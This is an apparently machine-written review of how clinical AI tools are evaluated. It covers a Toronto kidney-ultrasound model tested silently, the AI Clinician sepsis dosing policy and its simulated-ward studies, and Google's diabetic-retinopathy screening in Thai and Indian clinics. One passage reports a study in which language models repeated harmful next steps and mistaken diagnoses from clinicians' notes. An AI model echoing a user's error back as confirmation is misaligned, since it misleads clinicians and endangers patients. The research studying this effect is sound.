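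Kwong and colleagues also checked performance by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. They report sensitivity above 90% in every group and conclude that the model is safe across groups, but the samples are too small to support this. The 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six obstructed scans. Even if these came from six different girls, the true figure could be as low as 54%. For children with swelling in both kidneys, the 100% is based on a single scan. They also state that specificity was above 50% in every group, but their table gives 48% for swelling on the left.

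Success in Toronto did not guarantee the same performance elsewhere. Erdman, Rickard and colleagues (2024), in *The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management*, report sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 70% for 202 Toronto patients. For three other hospitals, they report only that sensitivity was at least 80% and specificity above 50%. *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis* (2024), a summary from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital where Lauren Erdman led the research, gives the higher Toronto figures as though they also applied to the other hospitals. A hospital relying on that summary might expect to miss no more than one surgical case in ten when it could miss one in five, and it would need its own silent evaluation to find out how the model performs on its patients.

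### What to record and when to stop

The 75 silent evaluations in the scoping review focused mainly on technical accuracy. McCradden and colleagues name local fairness checks and patient engagement among the neglected uses of silent evaluation, and the Toronto team attempted both. The team gave families a questionnaire after their appointments, and 68% of the 44 who answered supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that AI would replace contact with their doctor.

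A silent evaluation should record whether the necessary data arrive, how long the model takes and how many alarms it raises, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds results for subgroups and calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. A team should also keep the input files and the software version, or it may be unable to trace a fault. Some of these records are useful before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. For example, a daily count of alarms in Toronto would have exposed the problem within days, because no clinic sees only obstructed kidneys.

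The evaluation also needs to resemble the planned use. In Toronto, people selected the images and loaded them into the program. This took less than a minute on average, but it did not test an automatic connection to the hospital's computers. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at GOSH, another children's hospital, that predicts how long heart patients will stay. Researchers connected the model to the hospital's systems, where it made a prediction at each admission and stored it out of clinicians' sight. They followed 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 and reported monthly results, which can reveal a gradual decline that a single average would hide.

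Six months may be plenty for testing predictions of hospital stays, since the outcome is known at discharge, but far too short for rarer and slower outcomes. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a team needs roughly 140 patients who have the condition (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138). In the second Toronto round, 28 of the 202 children needed surgery, so the team would have needed about 1,000 children for that precision. At the pace of the first round, which enrolled 150 in five months, this would have taken almost three years. Technical faults show up much sooner, so a team can correct them in a short first round before starting a longer one to measure accuracy.

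A team running a silent trial should decide beforehand what results would justify moving to live use. The Toronto clinicians wanted 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction could be especially harmful. The broken model had 100% sensitivity, so it would have passed if that had been the only requirement. The team should also set a minimum specificity, based on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm is a minor problem if it only prompts a second look at the image, but one that prompts a renogram exposes a child to radiation unnecessarily. The team should also stop and investigate if the model fails to run on many patients or gives nearly everyone the same answer. If it changes the model as a result, it should test the new version on new patients, as the Toronto team did.

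### Withholding a warning that may be right

During a silent evaluation, the model may correctly flag an obstruction while the child's doctor, who cannot see the warning, sends the family home. The researchers do not know at the time whether the warning is correct. If they did, withholding it would seem hard to defend. In the first Toronto round, the model flagged every scan, including 136 of obstructed kidneys and 387 others, so a warning gave no information about whether a kidney was obstructed. The children also received the care they would have had without the study.

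The argument for withholding predictions from doctors weakens as evidence accumulates. By the end of the second round, the team had good reason to think the model missed few obstructions. Yet telling doctors about every alarm would have given them about four false alarms for each correct one, and would have turned the silent evaluation into a live one without the safeguards of a live study. The argument for withholding is also weaker when the condition is urgent. An infant with hydronephrosis will usually have another ultrasound within months, which gives doctors a second chance to notice an obstruction, but they have no such chance with a patient whose heart is about to stop. For urgent conditions, an independent person could review the most alarming predictions and contact the doctor under rules agreed in advance. The researchers would then have to report those patients separately, because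 the warning might have changed their treatment.

Silent evaluation also uses patients' data, often without asking them. In the later study by Khondker and colleagues, which reused the Toronto silent group, the ethics boards did not require parents' written consent because the data were anonymous. That is reasonable when the research cannot affect a child's care, but nearly a third of the families who answered the Toronto questionnaire did not support the use of AI. Putting up a notice in the clinic and letting families opt out would take little effort. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board must also determine whether the software counts as a medical device, which would bring further oversight.

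### What a hidden prediction cannot show

Keeping predictions from clinicians is difficult. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who leads the hydronephrosis clinic at SickKids, also oversaw the model and co-wrote the 2022 paper. During the silent phase, she began to anticipate how the model would classify a scan. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%, according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure to the model and call the effect induced belief revision.

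One clinician's record over three years, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that the model caused the change. Rickard might have ordered fewer scans anyway with growing experience. In its account, the hospital also doesn't say whether any child who went without a scan later needed surgery. But the possibility that the model influenced Rickard matters for silent evaluations, because if a clinician who has learned to make the same predictions as the model helps decide who has surgery, the model will appear more accurate than it is. The researchers suggest limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care.

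Even with perfect secrecy, a silent test cannot show how clinicians would use the score, which is the main clinical question. Cincinnati Children's estimates that the model could more than halve nuclear scans among children who do not need surgery, but only if clinicians skip the scan when the score is low. They might order it anyway to be safe, or trust a low score despite worrying signs in the child. The clinical team in Toronto expected the model to help, but nobody had yet used it to make a decision.

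Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* describes an attempt to expand silent evaluation into a "translational trial" that also covers human factors, law, costs and environmental effects. Researchers can study some of these early, for instance by asking clinicians to try the display on old cases. But as the list grows, the stage loses its advantage of being cheap.

The SickKids team planned to move to a clinical trial with informed consent. Rickard hopes the model will eventually serve communities without a urology specialist, where it might save families long trips to the hospital. Users there would have less experience choosing suitable ultrasound images and recognising wrong answers than the specialists in the clinic where the team tested the model.

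## A sepsis treatment adviser tested on doctors in simulation

The silent evaluation in Toronto could not show how clinicians would respond to the kidney model's predictions. Researchers at Imperial College London studied how doctors respond to a different kind of system, the AI Clinician, by showing them advice while they treated simulated patients. The researchers' system suggests drug doses for adults in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that begins with an infection.

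In sepsis, blood pressure can fall too low to supply the organs. Doctors have traditionally set a target blood pressure, given intravenous fluid until it stopped helping, and then added vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, it is becoming clear that a single target does not suit every patient, and experts still debate the balance between the two treatments. Too much fluid can damage the organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke.

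### How the AI Clinician learned

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program works out which series of decisions leads to the best final result. They never used the program to treat patients. They had records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston, and they trained the program on four fifths of them and kept the rest to check it.

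The team cut each record into four-hour blocks, covering up to three days around the start of sepsis. Each block held 48 pieces of information, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program grouped similar blocks into 750 states. In each state, a doctor could take one of 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each was no dose.

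Next, the team counted what happened after each action. If doctors gave a little fluid and no vasopressor to 200 patients in one state, and 120 of them were in a healthier state four hours later, the model would put the probability of that improvement at 60%. The team dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could choose only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

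The program gained 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. Since the points came only at the end, it had to work backwards to find the value of each earlier decision:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Here Q is the value of giving dose a to a patient in state s. T is the probability that the patient then moves to state s′, R is any reward for arriving there, and V is the value of being there. The sum runs over every state the patient might move to, and the factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The program began with random doses, calculated the value of every state, switched to the best dose in each one, and repeated this until the choices stopped changing. The result is a policy, a list of the 750 states with a recommended dose for each.

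The team built 500 models from different groupings of the patients, chose the one with the most reliably high score, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. The chosen model recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Under its policy, patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

### Why old records cannot show that the policy is safe

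On a scale from –100 to 100, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5 in those hospitals, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. Neither result can show that following the advice would save lives.

The team estimated the score with weighted importance sampling. Nobody had treated patients according to the policy, so the method gives more weight to the outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to make the same choices. For each four-hour block, the basic form of the method divides the probability that the policy would choose the dose the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios. If the policy allows only one dose in each block, a single mismatch reduces the weight to zero. With 13 blocks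 and an even chance of agreement in each, about one patient in 8,000 would match throughout (0.5¹³).

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how serious this is in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The team, which included Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who also worked on the AI Clinician, trained a similar policy on data from the same hospital. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the score, and those patients had unusually short stays. With one version of the method, the best-scoring policy was never to give fluid or vasopressors, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither.

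The link between matching doses and survival is no more reliable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose may just mean the patient was very ill. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that chose doses at random, and patients again appeared to do best when their doctors' doses matched the policy's.

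The score of 84.5 is suspiciously high. It implies that at most about 8% of patients would have died, compared with the 16.4% who actually died in those hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce deaths from sepsis had all failed. Better dosing of two familiar treatments might still reduce deaths, but halving mortality would be extraordinary, and a biased estimate is the more likely explanation.

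The records are also incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that cannot be recorded. Because an AI system has only the recorded data, it might recommend more fluid for a patient even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is swollen from too much fluid.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accept that the scoring method favours healthy patients when the policy is to give no drugs. They argue that this does not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors use. This answers one criticism, but the data still lack patients who were treated as the policy recommends. They do not claim otherwise, and they call the system "nowhere near ready"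 to serve as a medical device that recommends doses directly.

### Checking for dangerous doses

Experts can name some doses that are probably dangerous even without knowing the best one. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four such hazards and looked for them in 984,269 blocks of the Boston data. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

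| Hazard | How often doctors did it when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, but no fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, much fluid already retained and high central venous pressure, but the maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

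The AI Clinician chose hazardous doses less often than doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions across the four situations. The original system would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors.

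This is a modest improvement, given that the team had defined the hazards and trained the system to avoid them. Because the hazards are so clearly defined, a fixed rule that blocks the dose would prevent every case. The comparison also makes the doctors look worse than it should. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate, for example in patients who were dying or whose brain haemorrhage called for high blood pressure. They did not check whether patients who received the hazardous doses fared worse.

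### How advice changed prescriptions

A policy affects patients only through the doctors who read its advice, so the group also studied how doctors respond to that advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor had four practice cases and 12 study cases. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five features that most influenced which state the patient was assigned to.

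When doctors saw the AI's advice, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those that doctors wrote for the same patients without advice. When the advice included an explanation, the difference was 85 ml. When doctors saw information about other doctors' doses, the difference was 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. The pattern for vasopressors was similar. These figures count changes in either direction, so they include some ordinary disagreement between doctors, but they provide no evidence that the explanation made the advice more persuasive.

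The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and some said that the listed features made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations highly followed the advice no more closely than the others, so a team that relied on a satisfaction survey would have learned little about how explanations affected prescriptions. The experiment could not show whether the changes in prescriptions were improvements, because nobody knew the right doses.

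### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test in a hospital's simulation suite. Doctors could examine a mannequin patient with a working monitor and a paper chart beside it, while a researcher played the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each saw six patients. They prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw advice on a large screen, and could then change their prescription. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

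The researchers invented the advice rather than taking it from the AI Clinician, so that they could control its quality. They deliberately made it unsafe for two of each doctor's six patients, usually by recommending an extreme dose. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to give the doctors some initial trust in the system.

Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The study's abstract gives 92%, but that figure includes doctors who would have let the dose through and had asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague might well have caught the error, but the experiment did not test this. Doctors also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. In approximate numbers, the results were:

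| Advice | Would stop it | Would let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (76 cases) | 63 | 13 |
| Safe (152 cases) | 44 | 108 |

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script to try to talk each doctor out of their decision. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted a dose they had intended to stop. That is too few to estimate the risk reliably, but a test with one doctor at a computer would miss it.

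Doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, report that these doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. Doctors did not look clearly more at the four explanations beside it when the advice was unsafe, and Festor and colleagues found that they did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more. They seem to have noticed that a dose was strange without investigating why the system had recommended it.

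This is weak evidence against explanations in general. The study had 19 doctors, so it could easily have missed a real difference in attention. The team also showed the same explanations with safe and unsafe advice, so the study could not test whether a more revealing explanation would have exposed the error. Explanations may work better when users can check them against something they can see. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* supports this idea in chest X-ray reading.

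Explanations can also have side effects. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, users recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of negative cases when the AI listed the features behind its prediction, compared with 30% when they used a standard clinical score. The extra tests might be sensible caution or wasted effort, but a study that measured only diagnostic accuracy would not detect them.

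### Methods for studying users

The human factors work that DECIDE-AI covers often starts with task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and records who does each one and with what information. In intensive care, this could reveal a basic problem with the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues note that doctors usually prescribe a target, such as a blood pressure, rather than an hourly dose of these drugs. The nurse then adjusts the dose to reach the target. A system that gives doctors an exact dose may be advising the wrong person, or may change how doctors and nurses divide their work.

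In think-aloud testing, users say what they are thinking as they work. A doctor might say, "I can't tell whether this is the current dose or the recommended one," which would show the designers what to fix. Nagendran and colleagues point out that talking can change how people approach a task and adds to their mental effort. The method is therefore better for finding problems than for measuring how long a decision takes.

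Questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale are quicker. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system is easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. If a doctor answers 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3 to the favourable statements, subtracting 1 from each gives 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13. If the same doctor answers 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3 to the unfavourable ones, subtracting each from 5 gives 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 15. The total of 28 is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 70 out of 100. The score doesn't identify what is wrong with the system, and a system that users rate highly can still give dangerous advice.

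Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which users rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. Like the usability scale, it records opinions. In the simulated ward, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Questionnaires are more informative when researchers also record what people do.

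Researchers measure a learning curve by plotting performance against the number of cases a user has handled. Time per case is the obvious measure of performance, but for a decision support system they should also plot how often users accept bad advice, because a doctor may become faster partly by checking less. Six patients per doctor were far too few to show such a change.

An override rate, like the agreement rate in the wrist-fracture study, is hard to interpret unless researchers split it by whether the advice was right. In the simulated ward, doctors would have stopped 47% of all recommendations. That figure alone does not show whether they could tell unsafe advice from safe, but the separate rates of 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice show that they could. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the effect of treatment on an individual patient "largely unknowable", so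 it is hard to decide which advice was right in real sepsis care. A panel of experts who have not seen the advice can judge the doses instead, but they may share the habits that the system is meant to improve.

### When the errors are less obvious

The doctors in the simulated ward were specialists, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Automation bias can be much stronger in other circumstances. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

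*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors on less obvious errors. The sepsis model, which was not a language model, had seemed better than doctors overall in the records of 6,928 patients, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers gave complex cases to 228 American critical care doctors and randomly assigned each doctor to see one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few to avoid. Each doctor also treated one case without advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

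Without advice, doctors chose one of the top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, far more often than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. The improvement over unaided decisions was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the advice helped.

Some doctors trusted the system too much. Doctors who saw its advice chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But others used poor advice as a starting point for a similar but better treatment, for instance by accepting the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice would count this as rejection and miss the system's influence.

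Doctors who were shown options to avoid chose a top-rated treatment only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who were shown one recommendation. Some participants found several conflicting options confusing. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them more room to think, but the results suggest the opposite. Sensible ideas about a display can be wrong, which is one reason to test it on users.

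Researchers have found that doctors can trust language models too little or too much. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial as an example of doctors underusing accurate advice. As evidence that clinicians often make poor use of AI, they also cite a randomised trial of automation bias in diagnosis with a language model, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. The doctors in the 2026 trial had training in AI literacy, which Festor and colleagues recommend as a safeguard, so training alone may not be enough.

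Language models also have a problem the AI Clinician did not, because what users type can influence the advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a clinician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own list. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and negligible for Gemini 3 Pro. Many models also repeated harmful next steps from the notes.

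Lopez and colleagues tested models rather than doctors' decisions, but their results suggest that a doctor who describes a mistaken theory when asking for a second opinion may receive the same mistake back and take it as confirmation. Researchers studying users should therefore keep what the user typed as well as the model's answer. Where possible, they should also check what the model says when it isn't given the doctor's theory.

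### From the simulated ward to a real one

In a simulation, researchers can deliberately give doctors dangerous advice, which would be indefensible with real patients, and can show many doctors the same case. An early live study might run for months without producing enough dangerous recommendations to measure how often doctors catch them. The group's simulation produced 76 dangerous recommendations in sessions of about an hour each.

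But a third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, and a system that bad would never reach a ward. If only ten of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones. Doctors would probably not keep this up. After weeks of mostly sensible advice, they might stop checking it, or find the system tiresome and ignore it. Only a study of continued use can show which happens.

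The simulated ward also lacked time pressure and other patients needing attention, and each doctor made only one round of decisions per patient. On a real ward, a doctor can give some fluid, see how the patient responds, and reconsider an hour later. Reconsidering might limit the harm from a bad recommendation, but slightly wrong doses might also add up over several rounds.

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues wrote that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was ongoing. Two years later, Festor and colleagues wrote that the kind of system they were studying had not yet been deployed in clinical practice. They suggested that junior doctors might use some of these tools only when they have access to senior advice. In the simulation, juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and seniors 28%, but asking had no downside there, while on a night shift it may mean waking someone up.

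## A retinal screening system in Thai clinics

Unlike the simulated sepsis ward, the Thai clinics where Google tested its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had queues, and some patients had been waiting since six in the morning. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, though early treatment often prevents this. Screening programmes look for it by photographing the retina and having a trained person grade the images. Google's system grades them automatically.

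Thailand has too few people to screen all its patients with diabetes for retinopathy. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) report about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retina specialists. Half the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry set up a national programme in 2013 to screen at least 60% of patients, but it had reached fewer than half of them each year.

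### Accuracy on stored photographs

By 2016, Google had a model that performed about as well as eye doctors, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. Its sensitivity and specificity depended on where the developers set the threshold for a positive result. On 9,963 stored American images, sensitivity was 90.3% and specificity 98.1% at one threshold, and 97.5% and 93.4% at another, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025).

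Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then tested the algorithm on stored images from the Thai programme and compared it with the nurses, technicians and doctors who graded images for the programme. In detecting disease serious enough to refer, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the graders. These figures overstate the performance of both, because the specialist panel that set the correct grades mainly reviewed images on which the algorithm and the graders disagreed. When the team estimated the results of a full review, sensitivity fell to 86% for the algorithm and 61% for the graders.

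The comparison excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the algorithm, the grader or both had classified them as ungradable (too poor to assess). The team acknowledged that this may have inflated the algorithm's performance. In a clinic, someone still has to decide what to do for a patient whose image is ungradable.

### Eight months of clinic visits

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used the system. They regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months, watched nurses screen patients, and interviewed nurses and technicians. They did this alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy, to which patients had consented.

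Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, who was usually elsewhere. Most nurses felt able to recognise disease but could not judge its severity. They typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and waited one or two weeks for results. Some sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually had an answer within days. The whole process could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. The AI could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes, before the patient went home.

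The nurses hoped to improve their own grading by comparing it with the system's, and several wanted evidence they could show to doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues.

Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, which can affect the image because a retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain standard. It rejected more than a fifth of those taken in the clinics. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gives a range of 8% to 39% for the rejection rate in the Thai prospective study. If that range reflects differences between clinics, at least one clinic had a rate well above the average.

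Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the image and thought the trip unnecessary.

Nurses also spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Retaking a photograph is sensible, but editing one could be risky, because brightening a dark image might get it past the quality check without restoring the detail the algorithm relies on. In Toronto, a change of file format alone had made the kidney model useless.

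The internet connection caused further delays because the system sent each image to remote computers for analysis. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours. Without the system, clinics could photograph dozens in an hour. Patients liked getting an immediate result but complained about the wait.

The fieldwork also found benefits. Nurses could identify a positive result confidently and on the spot, which sped up referrals. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients alone and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients cared more about how the visit would go than about whether a person or a machine read their images.

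Field observation is good at finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. A questionnaire about ease of use would probably have missed that nurses were editing images, and the simulations used for the sepsis adviser would have revealed a slow connection only if the researchers had included one. Repeated visits can also show whether a difficulty fades as staff gain experience. But field observation is poor at measuring how common a problem is. The observations show that some patients faced trips their nurses considered needless, but not how many patients made such a trip or how many of them turned out to be healthy. People may also behave differently when they are being observed. The researchers worked for the company that made the system, which might have encouraged a favourable account, so their criticisms are fairly credible.

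### How a sensible threshold became a burden

Rejecting poor images is a reasonable safety measure, because a blur or dark area can hide signs of disease, and a system that graded the image anyway might wrongly reassure the patient. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues asked specialists to settle a sample of disagreements between the algorithm and local graders over whether stored Thai images were gradable. The specialists agreed with the algorithm 71% of the time. So when a nurse saw no disease in a rejected image, the image may have been too poor to judge.

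The threshold caused trouble because the original protocol automatically referred every patient whose image was ungradable. Suppose 100 patients are screened, 10 of them need a specialist, and the system rejects images from 20. If disease is as common among those 20 as among the rest, two of them need the referral and 18 do not. A stricter threshold would make the remaining results more reliable but send more healthy people to a distant hospital.

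Some of the 18 might still benefit from seeing a specialist, since cataracts, for example, can spoil a photograph and may need treatment. But a rejected image cannot show whether the patient's eye, the lighting or the nurse's technique caused the problem, and using a specialist appointment to find out is expensive.

In response to the fieldwork, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, although Beede gives no figures. In the invented example, specialists would review images from 20 patients instead of all 100. That would still save most of their time, but those 20 patients would not get an immediate answer, which was one of the system's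 main attractions.

Other solutions would act earlier. Better lighting would prevent some rejections, and *MIT Technology Review* mentions training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images. A model adapted this way would accept more images but might also make more mistakes, and testing it only on the images that the old version accepted would not reveal them.

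### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the system's accuracy in live use. Between December 2018 and March 2020, nine primary care sites in the national programme used it to screen adults with diabetes. The team considered 7,940 patients and analysed 7,651. It excluded people already known to have severe retinopathy, those who had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina, and those whose eyes could not be photographed.

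The system gave its result and referral recommendation in real time. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every image. A separate panel of American retina specialists graded a sample of the images to provide the reference answers. The main target was vision-threatening disease, meaning severe retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina.

| | AI system | Regional retina specialists |
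|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

For every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system would miss about nine and the specialists about 15, a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. About one in five of the system's positive results was wrong. Unlike the kidney model in Toronto, this system remained accurate on new patients, so the difficulties in the clinics did not come mainly from a failure to recognise disease.

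Patients who needed referral still had to find a specialist. In the study, 2,412 people (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, swelling, ungradable images or poor eyesight. These reasons are counted together, so it is impossible to tell how many referrals were due to image quality. Referrals at this rate would be hard for the country to absorb. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million patients in a year and referred the same share, there would be about 850,000 referrals, or nearly 570 for each ophthalmologist.

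In their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) call several of the system's supposed advantages "implied but unproven", including saving specialists' time and making patients more likely to attend after a referral. They also point out that the existing graders in the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so a cheaper arrangement in which those graders check the system might be less accurate than the one in the study. This limitation is serious because the shortage of specialists was the reason for introducing the system.

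### What the accuracy figures leave out

The fieldwork was published two years before DECIDE-AI and shows why the guideline's checklist covers more than whether results are correct.

| Finding in the clinics | Relevant DECIDE-AI items | Would sensitivity and specificity reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lighting and hurried photography produced unusable images | Input data (4, 9) | No, if the analysis leaves those images out |
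| Slow uploads kept patients waiting | Setting and workflow (5, 10b); indirect harm (13) | No |
| Rejected images led to extra trips | Workflow (5, 10b); harm (13) | Only if the analysis counts these referrals as false alarms |
| Nurses retook and edited images | Input data (4); human factors (7, 14) | No |
| Nurses could act on a positive result at once | Workflow (10b); human factors (14) | No |

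Item 11 of the guideline covers changes to the software or hardware, but the most useful change during the study, a new rule for ungradable images, altered neither. Authors would need to report it as part of the workflow. It deserves the same prominence as a software update, because readers cannot interpret the referral rate without knowing when the rule changed.

### Routine use in India and plans for Thailand

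The best evidence of the system's performance after deployment comes from southern India. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018 and has used the system, under the name ARDA, to screen more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues checked images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites, sampled roughly every three months between 2019 and mid-2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image.

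For the two most advanced stages of retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system rated four such cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to referral, so it missed none of the 146 patients who most needed referral. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The study also kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. Under a broader definition that included swelling at the centre of the retina, the system failed to refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease.

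Ungradable images remained common. The system rejected 20.9% of the sample for retinopathy grading, while the ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable, so it rejected at least 351 images that they could read. Its rejection rate was 32.5% among patients over 60, more than twice the rate among younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cataracts, similar clouding, and pupils that do not widen fully may be reasons.

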